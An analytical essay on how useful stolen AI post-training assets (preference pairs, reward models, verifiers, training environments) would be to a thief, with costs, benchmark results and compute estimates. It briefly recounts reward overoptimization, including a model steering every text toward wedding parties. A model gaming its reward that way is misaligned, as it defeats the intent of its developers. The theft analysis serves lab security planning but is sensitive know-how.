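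A thief with stolen preference data can run DPO directly on the pairs, or train a new reward model on them and then use reinforcement learning. DPO is much cheaper. *Tulu 3*, which describes the post-training of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, reports that DPO took 10 hours on 8 processors for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 processors for the 70-billion-parameter model. At the earlier price of $2 per processor-hour, that is about $160 and $2,400. In a separate comparison, the reward-model route took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one and ended with a slightly higher average score.

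### How much the pairs add

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller Tulu model averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning and 60.3 after DPO. The preference data behind that gain came from an elaborate process in which many models answered each prompt and GPT-4o graded the answers.

A much cruder dataset does about as well. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes DPO on the same fine-tuned Tulu model, using pairs of answers from two small open Qwen models and always treating the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The average score over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Averaging only what appear to be the nine benchmarks that Malik and colleagues used gives a rise from 53.6 to 61.2. Someone who had stolen Tulu's preference data would therefore have had no advantage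 over someone with two free models. About a third of the gain on those nine benchmarks came from AlpacaEval, which tests chat quality and on which the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1.

The gain for a reasoning model was smaller. DPO raised the average score of Ettinger and colleagues' development model by 2.6 points, closing 20% of the 12.9-point gap to Qwen 3 32B, which generated the chosen answers. DPO closed 61% of the gap on AIME 2025 and 17% on GPQA, but the model's score on one instruction-following test fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

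The preference stage was still useful alongside reinforcement learning with verifiers. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, DPO alone raised the average from 70.1 to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1.

Preference judgements seem easy to replace, at least at this level. *Tulu 3* compares five language models as judges of the same 10,000 prompts and responses, and the resulting models had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. The training settings mattered far more. On UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset, runs from one checkpoint with an average score of 55.7 ended between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on the algorithm and its settings. A thief who took the preference data without the settings could easily make a model worse, though the runs are short enough to try many settings.

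Automatic pipelines produced all of these pairs. Frontier labs also pay specialists to compare answers to hard questions in medicine, law or engineering, and nobody has published a test of how much these comparisons add over free ones. A thief would probably find the specialists' comparisons the hardest part of a stolen preference dataset to replace.

### Whose mistakes the pairs describe

Suppose a lab's model sometimes fails to subtract the overlap in the maths prompt and answers 52. The lab's preference data will contain pairs that contrast this mistake with a correct derivation. The attacker's weaker model may make a different mistake, such as counting 100 as a number below 100 and answering 47. Training the attacker's model on the lab's pairs lowers the probability of the first mistake, which it rarely makes, and does little to correct the second.

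Every stolen preference pair is off-policy for the thief, meaning it was built from the answers of a model other than the one being trained. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compares such pairs with on-policy ones, which are built from the trained model's own answers. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on pairs built from its own answers. When the pairs came from another model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. Poor answers from the smaller model don't explain this well, since aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own pairs.

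*Tulu 3* reports an experiment that kept the prompts from three public preference datasets but replaced the answers and judgements with new ones from the paper's own pipeline. Models trained on the new versions did better than models trained on the originals. If that holds for a lab's data, a thief might do best to use only the stolen prompts and generate new answers and judgements for them.

Other results are more favorable to the thief. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral model with very little post-training achieved a clearly higher win rate on AlpacaEval when trained on off-policy answers from stronger models than on its own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been thoroughly post-trained, did worse with off-policy answers. A thief who starts from a fresh base model is closer to the Mistral case.

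The type of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as maths, and makes little difference on open-ended ones. Its experiments support this. If so, stolen pairs for the career prompt should transfer better than pairs for the maths prompt. Olmo 3 doesn't fit this pattern well, because its pairs were entirely off-policy and its largest gains were in maths and code. However, the Olmo pairs contrasted a strong model's answer with a very weak model's, so they taught a broad difference in quality rather than how to correct one model's particular errors.

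A thief can also reduce the mismatch before running DPO. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a test on models that handle both images and text, using preference data that another team had gathered for a different series of models. Plain DPO on this data converged slowly. Fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers first, then using the result as the reference model for DPO, made training more stable but required an extra training run.

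The closest public parallel to training a different base model on stolen preference data is in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reused Olmo 3's preference data on a model of a different design, in which each token passes through only a few of 64 small networks called experts. Their first attempt at direct preference optimization (DPO) left the model worse than before. A mechanism that evens out the use of the experts kept changing which experts processed each token, and the preference data helped only after the team switched that mechanism off. A thief in this position would need engineers who can diagnose such a failure.

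Good preference data can also be useful for training more than one model family. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares public datasets by using each to train both a Llama and a Qwen model. A smaller mixture, selected from those datasets by answer quality and preference consistency, beat Tulu's mixture on nearly every test for both models.

Labs deal with the mismatch by collecting new comparisons as their model improves. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta gathered human comparisons in weekly batches, drew the answers from its latest chat models, and retrained the reward model before the next round of training. A preference archive built this way contains comparisons from successive versions of the model. The early comparisons, which show the errors of an immature model, might suit a thief's weaker base model better than the most recent ones.

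### Ranking and filtering with a stolen reward model

A stolen reward model is useful even without further training. The thief can have the base model write several answers to each prompt, score them with the reward model and keep the best, which is called best-of-$n$ sampling. If the base model answers the maths prompt correctly 10% of the time and the reward model always recognises a correct answer, the best of 16 attempts is right 81% of the time. If the base model is right only 0.01% of the time, that figure falls to 0.16%.

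Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers written by the fine-tuned Tulu model. Reward models that did better on their benchmark of scoring accuracy tended to choose better answers (correlation 0.87). Some of the best choices came from reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different post-trained model from the one that wrote the answers. So a stolen reward model can probably rank answers from whichever model the thief uses.

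The drawback is that the thief has to generate 16 answers every time a user asks a question. With filtering, the thief instead generates many answers once, before training, keeps those with the highest scores and fine-tunes the base model on them. Filtering may not add much for reasoning traces, since Guha and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing poor ones. It might help more with open-ended answers like the career list, for which a thief has no other automatic check.

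### The best that reinforcement learning could do

Reinforcement learning can in principle take more from a reward model than ranking does, because the policy itself changes. The formula for the ideal policy, which appeared earlier without proof, shows the limit. Take one prompt $x$ and write the objective, reward minus penalty, as a single average over the policy's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

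The lower part of the last fraction isn't yet a set of probabilities, because it doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum,

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

gives a proper policy, $\pi^*(y|x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

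The last term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy's probabilities are therefore proportional to the reference probabilities times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

Now let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $\beta=0.2$. Each right answer gains a factor of $e^{5}\approx148$ over each wrong one. If the reference model is right with probability $p$, the ideal policy is right with probability

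$$p^*=\frac{148\,p}{148\,p+(1-p)}.$$

Accuracy rises to about 94% for a base model that starts at 10%, but only to about 1.5% for one that starts at 0.01%.

These figures assume a faultless scorer and training that finds the best possible policy. In practice, with eight attempts per prompt, the stronger base model produces at least one right answer 57% of the time. The weaker model does so in only about one of every 1,250 sets of eight attempts, and the other sets contain no right answer to reward. Training on easier prompts could raise the weaker model's chances on the hard one, but the attacker would need to find those prompts.

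### A reward model on a base it wasn't built for

A real reward model makes errors that depend partly on which model wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues tested this by training the same fine-tuned Tulu model against 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 before this training. The table leaves out three reward models with deliberately poor scoring. Its accuracy column gives scores on *RewardBench 2*, which asks for the best of four answers in most of its six areas, so guessing would score about 25.

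| Reward model built on | Preference data | Accuracy | Best of 16 | Tulu after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | Tulu's, alone or with Skywork's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 8B | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu's, alone or with Skywork's | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the most accurate and the best at ranking, but they added at most 2.3 points in PPO. Those built on Tulu itself added 5.4 to 6.6 points. Training data from other prompts also reduced the gain, though by less.

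This is worse for a thief than it looks, because Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their post-training. A lab's reward model and a thief's base model would normally be unrelated. Malik and colleagues also used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, since mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. Their results don't show how a completely unrelated pair would perform.

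Reward models in the matching group with accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all led to about the same result, roughly what DPO achieved with the same preference data. In this setting, a thief who already had an adequate reward model would have gained little by stealing an excellent one. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe rather than use its weights. A thief with the preference data can follow that advice by training a new reward model on their own base model, but a thief with only the finished reward model can't follow it directly.

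The mismatch may arise partly because reward models favour writing from the model family they were built on. In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models built on a given model ranked that family's answers slightly higher than other reward models did. A stolen reward model might therefore steer the copy towards the lab's style, which would help a thief who wants to reproduce the product's behaviour more than one who wants higher benchmark scores.

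### Why an accurate scorer can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a more precise explanation. Accuracy measures only whether the scorer puts answers in the right order. Reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be far enough apart. Razin and colleagues call this spread the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

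taken over the answers that the policy itself is likely to write. Imagine a scorer that gives a good career list 0.51 and a bad one 0.50. It is always right, but its scores barely tell the policy which way to move.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power of $-1/3$. In the right-or-wrong example, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the base that is right 10% of the time and about 0.0001 for the one that is right 0.01% of the time. If all prompts were like this one and everything else stayed equal, the lower limit on training time would be almost ten times as high for the weaker base, and the actual time could be much longer.

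They also tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with reward models trained on different proportions of the policy's own answers. A larger reward model served as the true judge. For comparison, they made a scorer with perfect accuracy and low variance by shrinking the gaps between that judge's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model's training pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
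|---|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate scorer improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the rise in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94, so accuracy still helped predict it.

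A stolen reward model resembles the third row, because the thief's base model wrote none of the answers in its training pairs. It would score well on a benchmark of other models' answers, but its scores would be less accurate and less varied on answers from the thief's own model. If a frontier lab trained the reward model to tell excellent answers from good ones, it might also give nearly the same low score to everything a weak base model writes.

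Transfer between families may still work, however. Razin and colleagues also trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 models against four public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma. Which reward model helped most depended on the policy. Training against the one with the highest variance, a small Gemma model, produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but the model was too inaccurate for this to yield the largest real improvement. A thief would have to test a stolen reward model on a particular base model to find out whether it helps.

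### Training too hard against the score

Even a well-matched reward model stops being useful if training goes on too long. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an accident at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team trained a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, so the GPT model learned to steer every text towards one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy's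 score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They plotted the gold score against how far the policy had moved, using the KL divergence from its starting point. The unit, the nat, comes from natural logarithms. At 6 nats, the policy's typical answer is about 400 times as probable as it was before training. For best-of-$n$ sampling the distance is exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed two simple curves:

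$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $a$ is the early benefit per unit of distance and $b$ is how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at 1 when $d=2$, or about 150 samples, and falls to 0.75 by 22,000 samples. For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Reinforcement learning moves much further than best-of-$n$ for the same benefit, so distances can't be compared across methods.

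Larger proxy reward models and more preference data delayed the decline. A penalty on KL divergence only stopped the policy earlier and didn't improve its score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. If that holds more widely, a thief could use a lab's training logs to estimate roughly when to stop.

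Without such logs, a thief sees only the stolen reward model's score, which keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall. Benchmarks can reveal the decline in maths or code. For advice, writing or judgement, the thief would need people or another trusted judge to assess the answers, which is the job the stolen model was supposed to do.

Training directly on stolen preference pairs doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so an attacker with a weak base model would probably see overoptimization sooner.

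A lab can postpone the decline by gathering fresh judgements and retraining the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final score. The second round adds $0.69\,bd$, but the fifth adds only $0.22\,bd$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes how retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. A thief with a fixed copy of the reward model is limited to the first round unless they can supply new judgements.

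### How a stolen reward model compares with free ones

Good public alternatives to a stolen reward model already exist. When Malik and colleagues compared existing models in 2025, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored highest, at 84.1. It beat two commercial models acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5). The Skywork model was weaker in some areas, scoring 66.3 on following exact instructions and 77.6 on maths, where Gemini scored 89.8.

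*RewardBench 2* scores are a weak guide to the results of reinforcement learning. The original RewardBench has the same limitation. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on that benchmark went with worse results after training. No public benchmark covers the reward models that frontier labs keep private. A stolen one would probably be most valuable where free ones are of little use, such as for long agent tasks, specialist work, or the lab's own choices about tone and refusals.

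### Turning one asset into the other

A thief with enough preference data can train a reward model on it. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tested were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating a small set four times didn't. A thief who takes only a sample of a lab's archive could therefore have too little data to train a useful reward model. With enough data, the thief can choose the new reward model's base model and remove pairs that look wrong, but has to redo the lab's tuning.

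A thief can also use a stolen reward model to make preference data. The thief's own model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes reward models as possible judges for this kind of on-policy data, which a developer can generate in one batch before training. The new pairs contain the mistakes of the thief's own model, so they avoid the main weakness of stolen pairs. However, a reward model's file contains no prompts, so the thief has to find some that cover the right skills.

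The thief could also use those machine-made labels to train a new reward model from their own base model. Gao and colleagues did much the same when they trained proxies on the gold model's judgements. This might recover some of the gain that Malik and colleagues saw disappear when the scorer and the policy came from different models, though nobody has published a test of it. The new scorer would inherit the stolen one's errors and add its own. If the stolen model can't distinguish the thief's better answers from the worse ones, its labels will be little better than guesses.

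## What can a thief do with stolen verifiers, rubrics and training environments?

A thief can use stolen verifiers and environments to train almost any base model, because a program that checks an answer gives the same result whichever model wrote it. A stolen reward model lacks this advantage. But reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the base model already sometimes produces, and it needs far more compute than fine-tuning on traces. Some of these assets have free equivalents, so they are barely worth stealing.

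### What is secret, and what it costs to rebuild

The program that checks the answer to the maths prompt contains no secrets. Olmo 3's version is public and uses a free algebra library. A lab's maths collection is valuable for its problems, which have to be hard, have confirmed answers and suit the model's current level. Even these have decent public substitutes, such as Polaris, a collection of 53,000 problems.

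In a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe the market for the other assets, based on interviews with 18 people at environment companies and AI labs. Most of those who discussed prices put a single task, including its grader, at $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. Maths tasks are easy to make, and one interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking.

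Unit tests are useless unless the software they test is installed and running. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, describes an automatic way to assemble coding tasks that include both the tests and the working software. DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, each paired with the change that fixed the bug. It filtered these pairs, then used an AI agent to install each project and run its tests. DeepSeek kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that already passed.

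DeepSeek trained on 24,667 of these coding tasks. At market prices they would have cost between $5 million and $49 million, though DeepSeek presumably paid much less by automating the work. The bugs and fixes are public, but the selection, the working installations and any hidden tests (tests the model can't see while it works) are secret.

The secret part of an expert rubric is its criteria. A rubric for a medical question records which points a specialist considers essential and how much each is worth. The wording of the grading prompt may also reflect many trials in which the lab adjusted it until the grading model's scores matched those of the lab's experts. All this is text, so a thief could copy thousands of rubrics in a small file, while replacing them would mean hiring the specialists again.

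Full software environments cost the most. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that a website replica often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack. Such a replica can support hundreds of tasks, each with its own prompt and grader.

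| Asset | What is secret | Cost to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answer checker | Very little, except perhaps the hardest problems and their answers | Almost nothing |
| Unit tests for a coding task | The choice of bug, the working installation and the hidden tests | Usually $200–$2,000 per task, less with automation |
| Expert rubric and grading prompt | The criteria, their weights and the tuning of the prompt | Mainly specialists' time |
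| Full software environment | The replica, its data, its tasks and its hidden tests | About $20,000–$300,000, plus the cost of each task |

Automation can also reduce the cost of building full environments. DeepSeek gave an agent a category, such as planning a trip, along with a command line and a search tool. The agent gathered data, wrote tools for using it, and created a simple task with a solution and a checking program. It then made the task harder in steps, revising the solution and the checker each time until the solution passed. This produced 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. The method depends on tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning an itinerary that must satisfy a dozen conditions about hotels, prices and ratings. It is less useful for work whose quality only an expert can judge.

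Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments and that spending might grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Anthropic had only discussed the larger sum, so the lower figure may better reflect what labs had bought by then.

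A thief avoids these costs but still has to pay for training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that labs spend about $2,400 on compute per task during reinforcement learning. Suppose a lab pays $300,000 for a replica and $1,000 each for 300 tasks. Stealing them would save the thief $600,000, but training on them at Mechanize's rate would cost $720,000.

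The lab can also lose more than it paid to build the asset. An exclusive environment costs four to five times as much as one the vendor can sell to several labs, and theft by a competitor destroys that exclusivity.

### Why a verifier works on someone else's model

The maths verifier gives an answer of 46 the same score whether it came from the lab's best model or a weak base model, and regardless of how either model divides text into tokens. A reward model, by contrast, is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. The verifier's scores also can't bunch together, as a reward model's can on unfamiliar answers. If a base model solves a problem half the time, half its attempts score 1 and half score 0.

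Experiments with public answer keys support this. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), training on the same maths problems and answers improved models from both the Qwen and OLMo families. The tools and checkers in DeepSeek's synthetic tasks could also distinguish good attempts from bad ones by other companies' models, though DeepSeek didn't train those models on the tasks. On a sample of 50 tasks, DeepSeek's own V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 34%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5 62%.

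A thief would still have to adapt a model to work with the stolen verifiers and environments. A verifier has to extract the final answer from the model's output, and a base model may not put the answer where the verifier can find it. An agent environment requires the model to call its tools in a particular format. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning usually solves both problems.

But the training may not carry over from one kind of task to another. DeepSeek trained a supervised fine-tuned version of V3.2 only on the synthetic tasks, and its scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it hadn't seen in training. Reinforcement learning in coding and search environments alone didn't improve those scores. A thief who stole only a lab's coding environments could probably use them to improve a model at coding but not at much else.

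### When a weak base model learns nothing

Suppose a base model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently, and the thief samples $G$ attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^{G}.$$

This formula gives the earlier figures for 16 attempts: a base model that succeeds 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of at least one success, and one that succeeds 0.01% of the time has about a 0.16% chance. Over a collection the size of DeepSeek's 4,417 synthetic tasks, the stronger model would succeed at least once on about 3,600 tasks and the weaker one on about seven.

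On each of the remaining tasks, every advantage in GRPO is zero, so the thief spends compute on 16 attempts and the model doesn't change. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the tasks a model would need to learn from to extend its abilities. The weaker base model would need about 7,000 attempts at a single task to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

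Labs choose tasks to avoid this problem for their own models. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success. DeepSeek kept only those synthetic tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that barely passes such a filter for the lab's model may be too hard for a thief's weaker model.

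Tasks that the lab no longer uses could therefore be more valuable to a thief than its current ones. One interviewee described discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and those discarded tasks may be at the right level for a weaker base model. A thief would also want the harder tasks, because tasks that a model never passes at first can become learnable after it has practised on easier ones. Sorting the tasks by difficulty for a new model takes computing power but no special expertise.

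A thief with verifiers and a few well-chosen reasoning traces might do much better than one with verifiers alone. Cai and colleagues had a model attempt each problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how soon it first answered correctly. They picked ten that the model could solve only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach, had a teacher model write solutions to them, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions before running GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times. On average across five models and three sets of maths problems, the share solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning with the same kind of verifier lowered it by 0.5 points.

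A thief could also run a stronger open model on the stolen tasks and fine-tune the weaker base model on the successful runs. Labs already use environments this way to make training examples. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer this method to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning is hard to get working at large scale.

### Does training with verifiers add ability?

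Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The answer determines how strong a thief's base model must be for stolen verifiers to be useful.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@$k$, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With one attempt, models trained with verifiers beat their base models on maths, code and visual reasoning, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

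A base model might reach the right maths answer by luck if it guesses often enough. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes good solutions more likely without creating new ones, and may make some rare solutions disappear. Distillation, by contrast, gave student models new ways of reasoning.

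NVIDIA researchers were more optimistic. They reported that training for many more steps, using a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), could expand the range of problems a model can solve. Progress eventually levelled off, and the company developed a successor to get past the plateau. The length of training may explain part of the disagreement, since one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for only 832 steps, while ProRL ran for roughly 2,000.

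A newer result supports a position between the two. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen maths model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. Much of the benefit of short training came from teaching the model to lay out its answers properly. Longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

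The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model that solves a problem 0.01% of the time will fail all 256 attempts in about 97% of tests, so researchers using pass@256 will usually conclude that the problem is beyond it. If training raised its success rate to 5%, the thief would have a more useful model, whether researchers called this a new ability or an amplified old one.

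Even on the pessimistic view, stolen verifiers have considerable value, because users usually want a right answer on the first attempt. A model that goes from solving a class of problems 10% of the time to solving them 90% of the time is a much better product, even if it could already solve them all in principle. But these studies used short maths and coding problems and mostly models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether thousands of long practice sessions in a software environment would teach skills that the base model almost never shows. Yue and colleagues suggest that training with many rounds of interaction might overcome the limits they found.

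### When random rewards work as well

Shao and colleagues found another reason to be careful about crediting a model's improvement to its verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a different reward rule in each run. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points from a starting score of 49.4. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

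The useless rewards mostly failed on other model families. With them, OLMo 2 models' scores stayed about the same, and improved much only with correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Even for Qwen, correct rewards did clearly better on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after all the models' training data was collected. The useless rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

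Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. It did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those two accuracies stayed the same, using code in every answer would raise the overall score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, so more frequent use of code can't explain the whole improvement from random rewards.

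*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations:

- The clipping in GRPO may strengthen habits that are already common in the model, even when the reward carries no information. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* favours this explanation.
- Qwen may have seen the test questions in pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers.
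- The effect may depend on a model's general strength. Some researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) also argues that useless rewards can help models that haven't seen the test questions.

The question remains open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of OLMo 2 responded differently to identical answers and identical random rewards. In another test, with strings of random tokens as prompts, the results depended sharply on whether a maths instruction was included. The starting model and the prompt can evidently bring out useful behaviour even when the reward carries no useful information.

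A thief who trains a Qwen base model with a lab's stolen verifiers could see a large rise on an old benchmark and wrongly credit the verifiers. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers raised Qwen's score only 7.7 points more than rewarding answers at random. Public studies that use Qwen and old tests will also overstate a verifier's value, so results on OLMo or on new questions are a safer guide.

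### How much computing it takes

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used over 400,000 GPU hours to study how performance grows with training. Its longest run took 100,000 GPU hours for a model with only 8 billion parameters. That would cost $200,000 at the $2 an hour used earlier, compared with about $11,000 for fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 traces. The actual cost would be higher because the study used newer, more expensive processors.

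They found that the pass rate $R_C$ on new problems followed an S-shaped curve as the amount of computing $C$ increased:

$$R_C=R_0+(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling that training approaches, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that achieves half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ were 1, the model would achieve three quarters of the possible gain with three times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and 90% with nine times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$.

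This predictability would help a thief, who could train briefly on a stolen collection, estimate the ceiling and decide whether to continue. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their long run and predicted the second half accurately. The curve applies only to one model and one set of training data, though, so a thief with a different base model couldn't use the lab's own curve to predict results.

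A good base model would give a thief a better result and also reduce the compute needed for training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that a much larger model in the same experiments matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Frontier labs spend much more. Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model trained without demonstrations, at 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the pre-training cost. If pre-training cost about the same for both models, V3.2's post-training took at least 270,000 GPU hours, worth over $530,000 at $2 an hour. Khatri and colleagues also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

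The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this spending improves models relatively little. He estimates that reinforcement learning compute must increase about 10,000-fold to match the benefit of a 100-fold increase in the compute a model uses to answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind such estimates are limited.

Any group able to break into a major lab could afford half a million dollars. Not knowing how to run the training may be a greater obstacle. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. A thief wouldn't learn this technique from a verifier file, but someone could explain it in a sentence, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that valuable techniques can leak through ordinary conversation.

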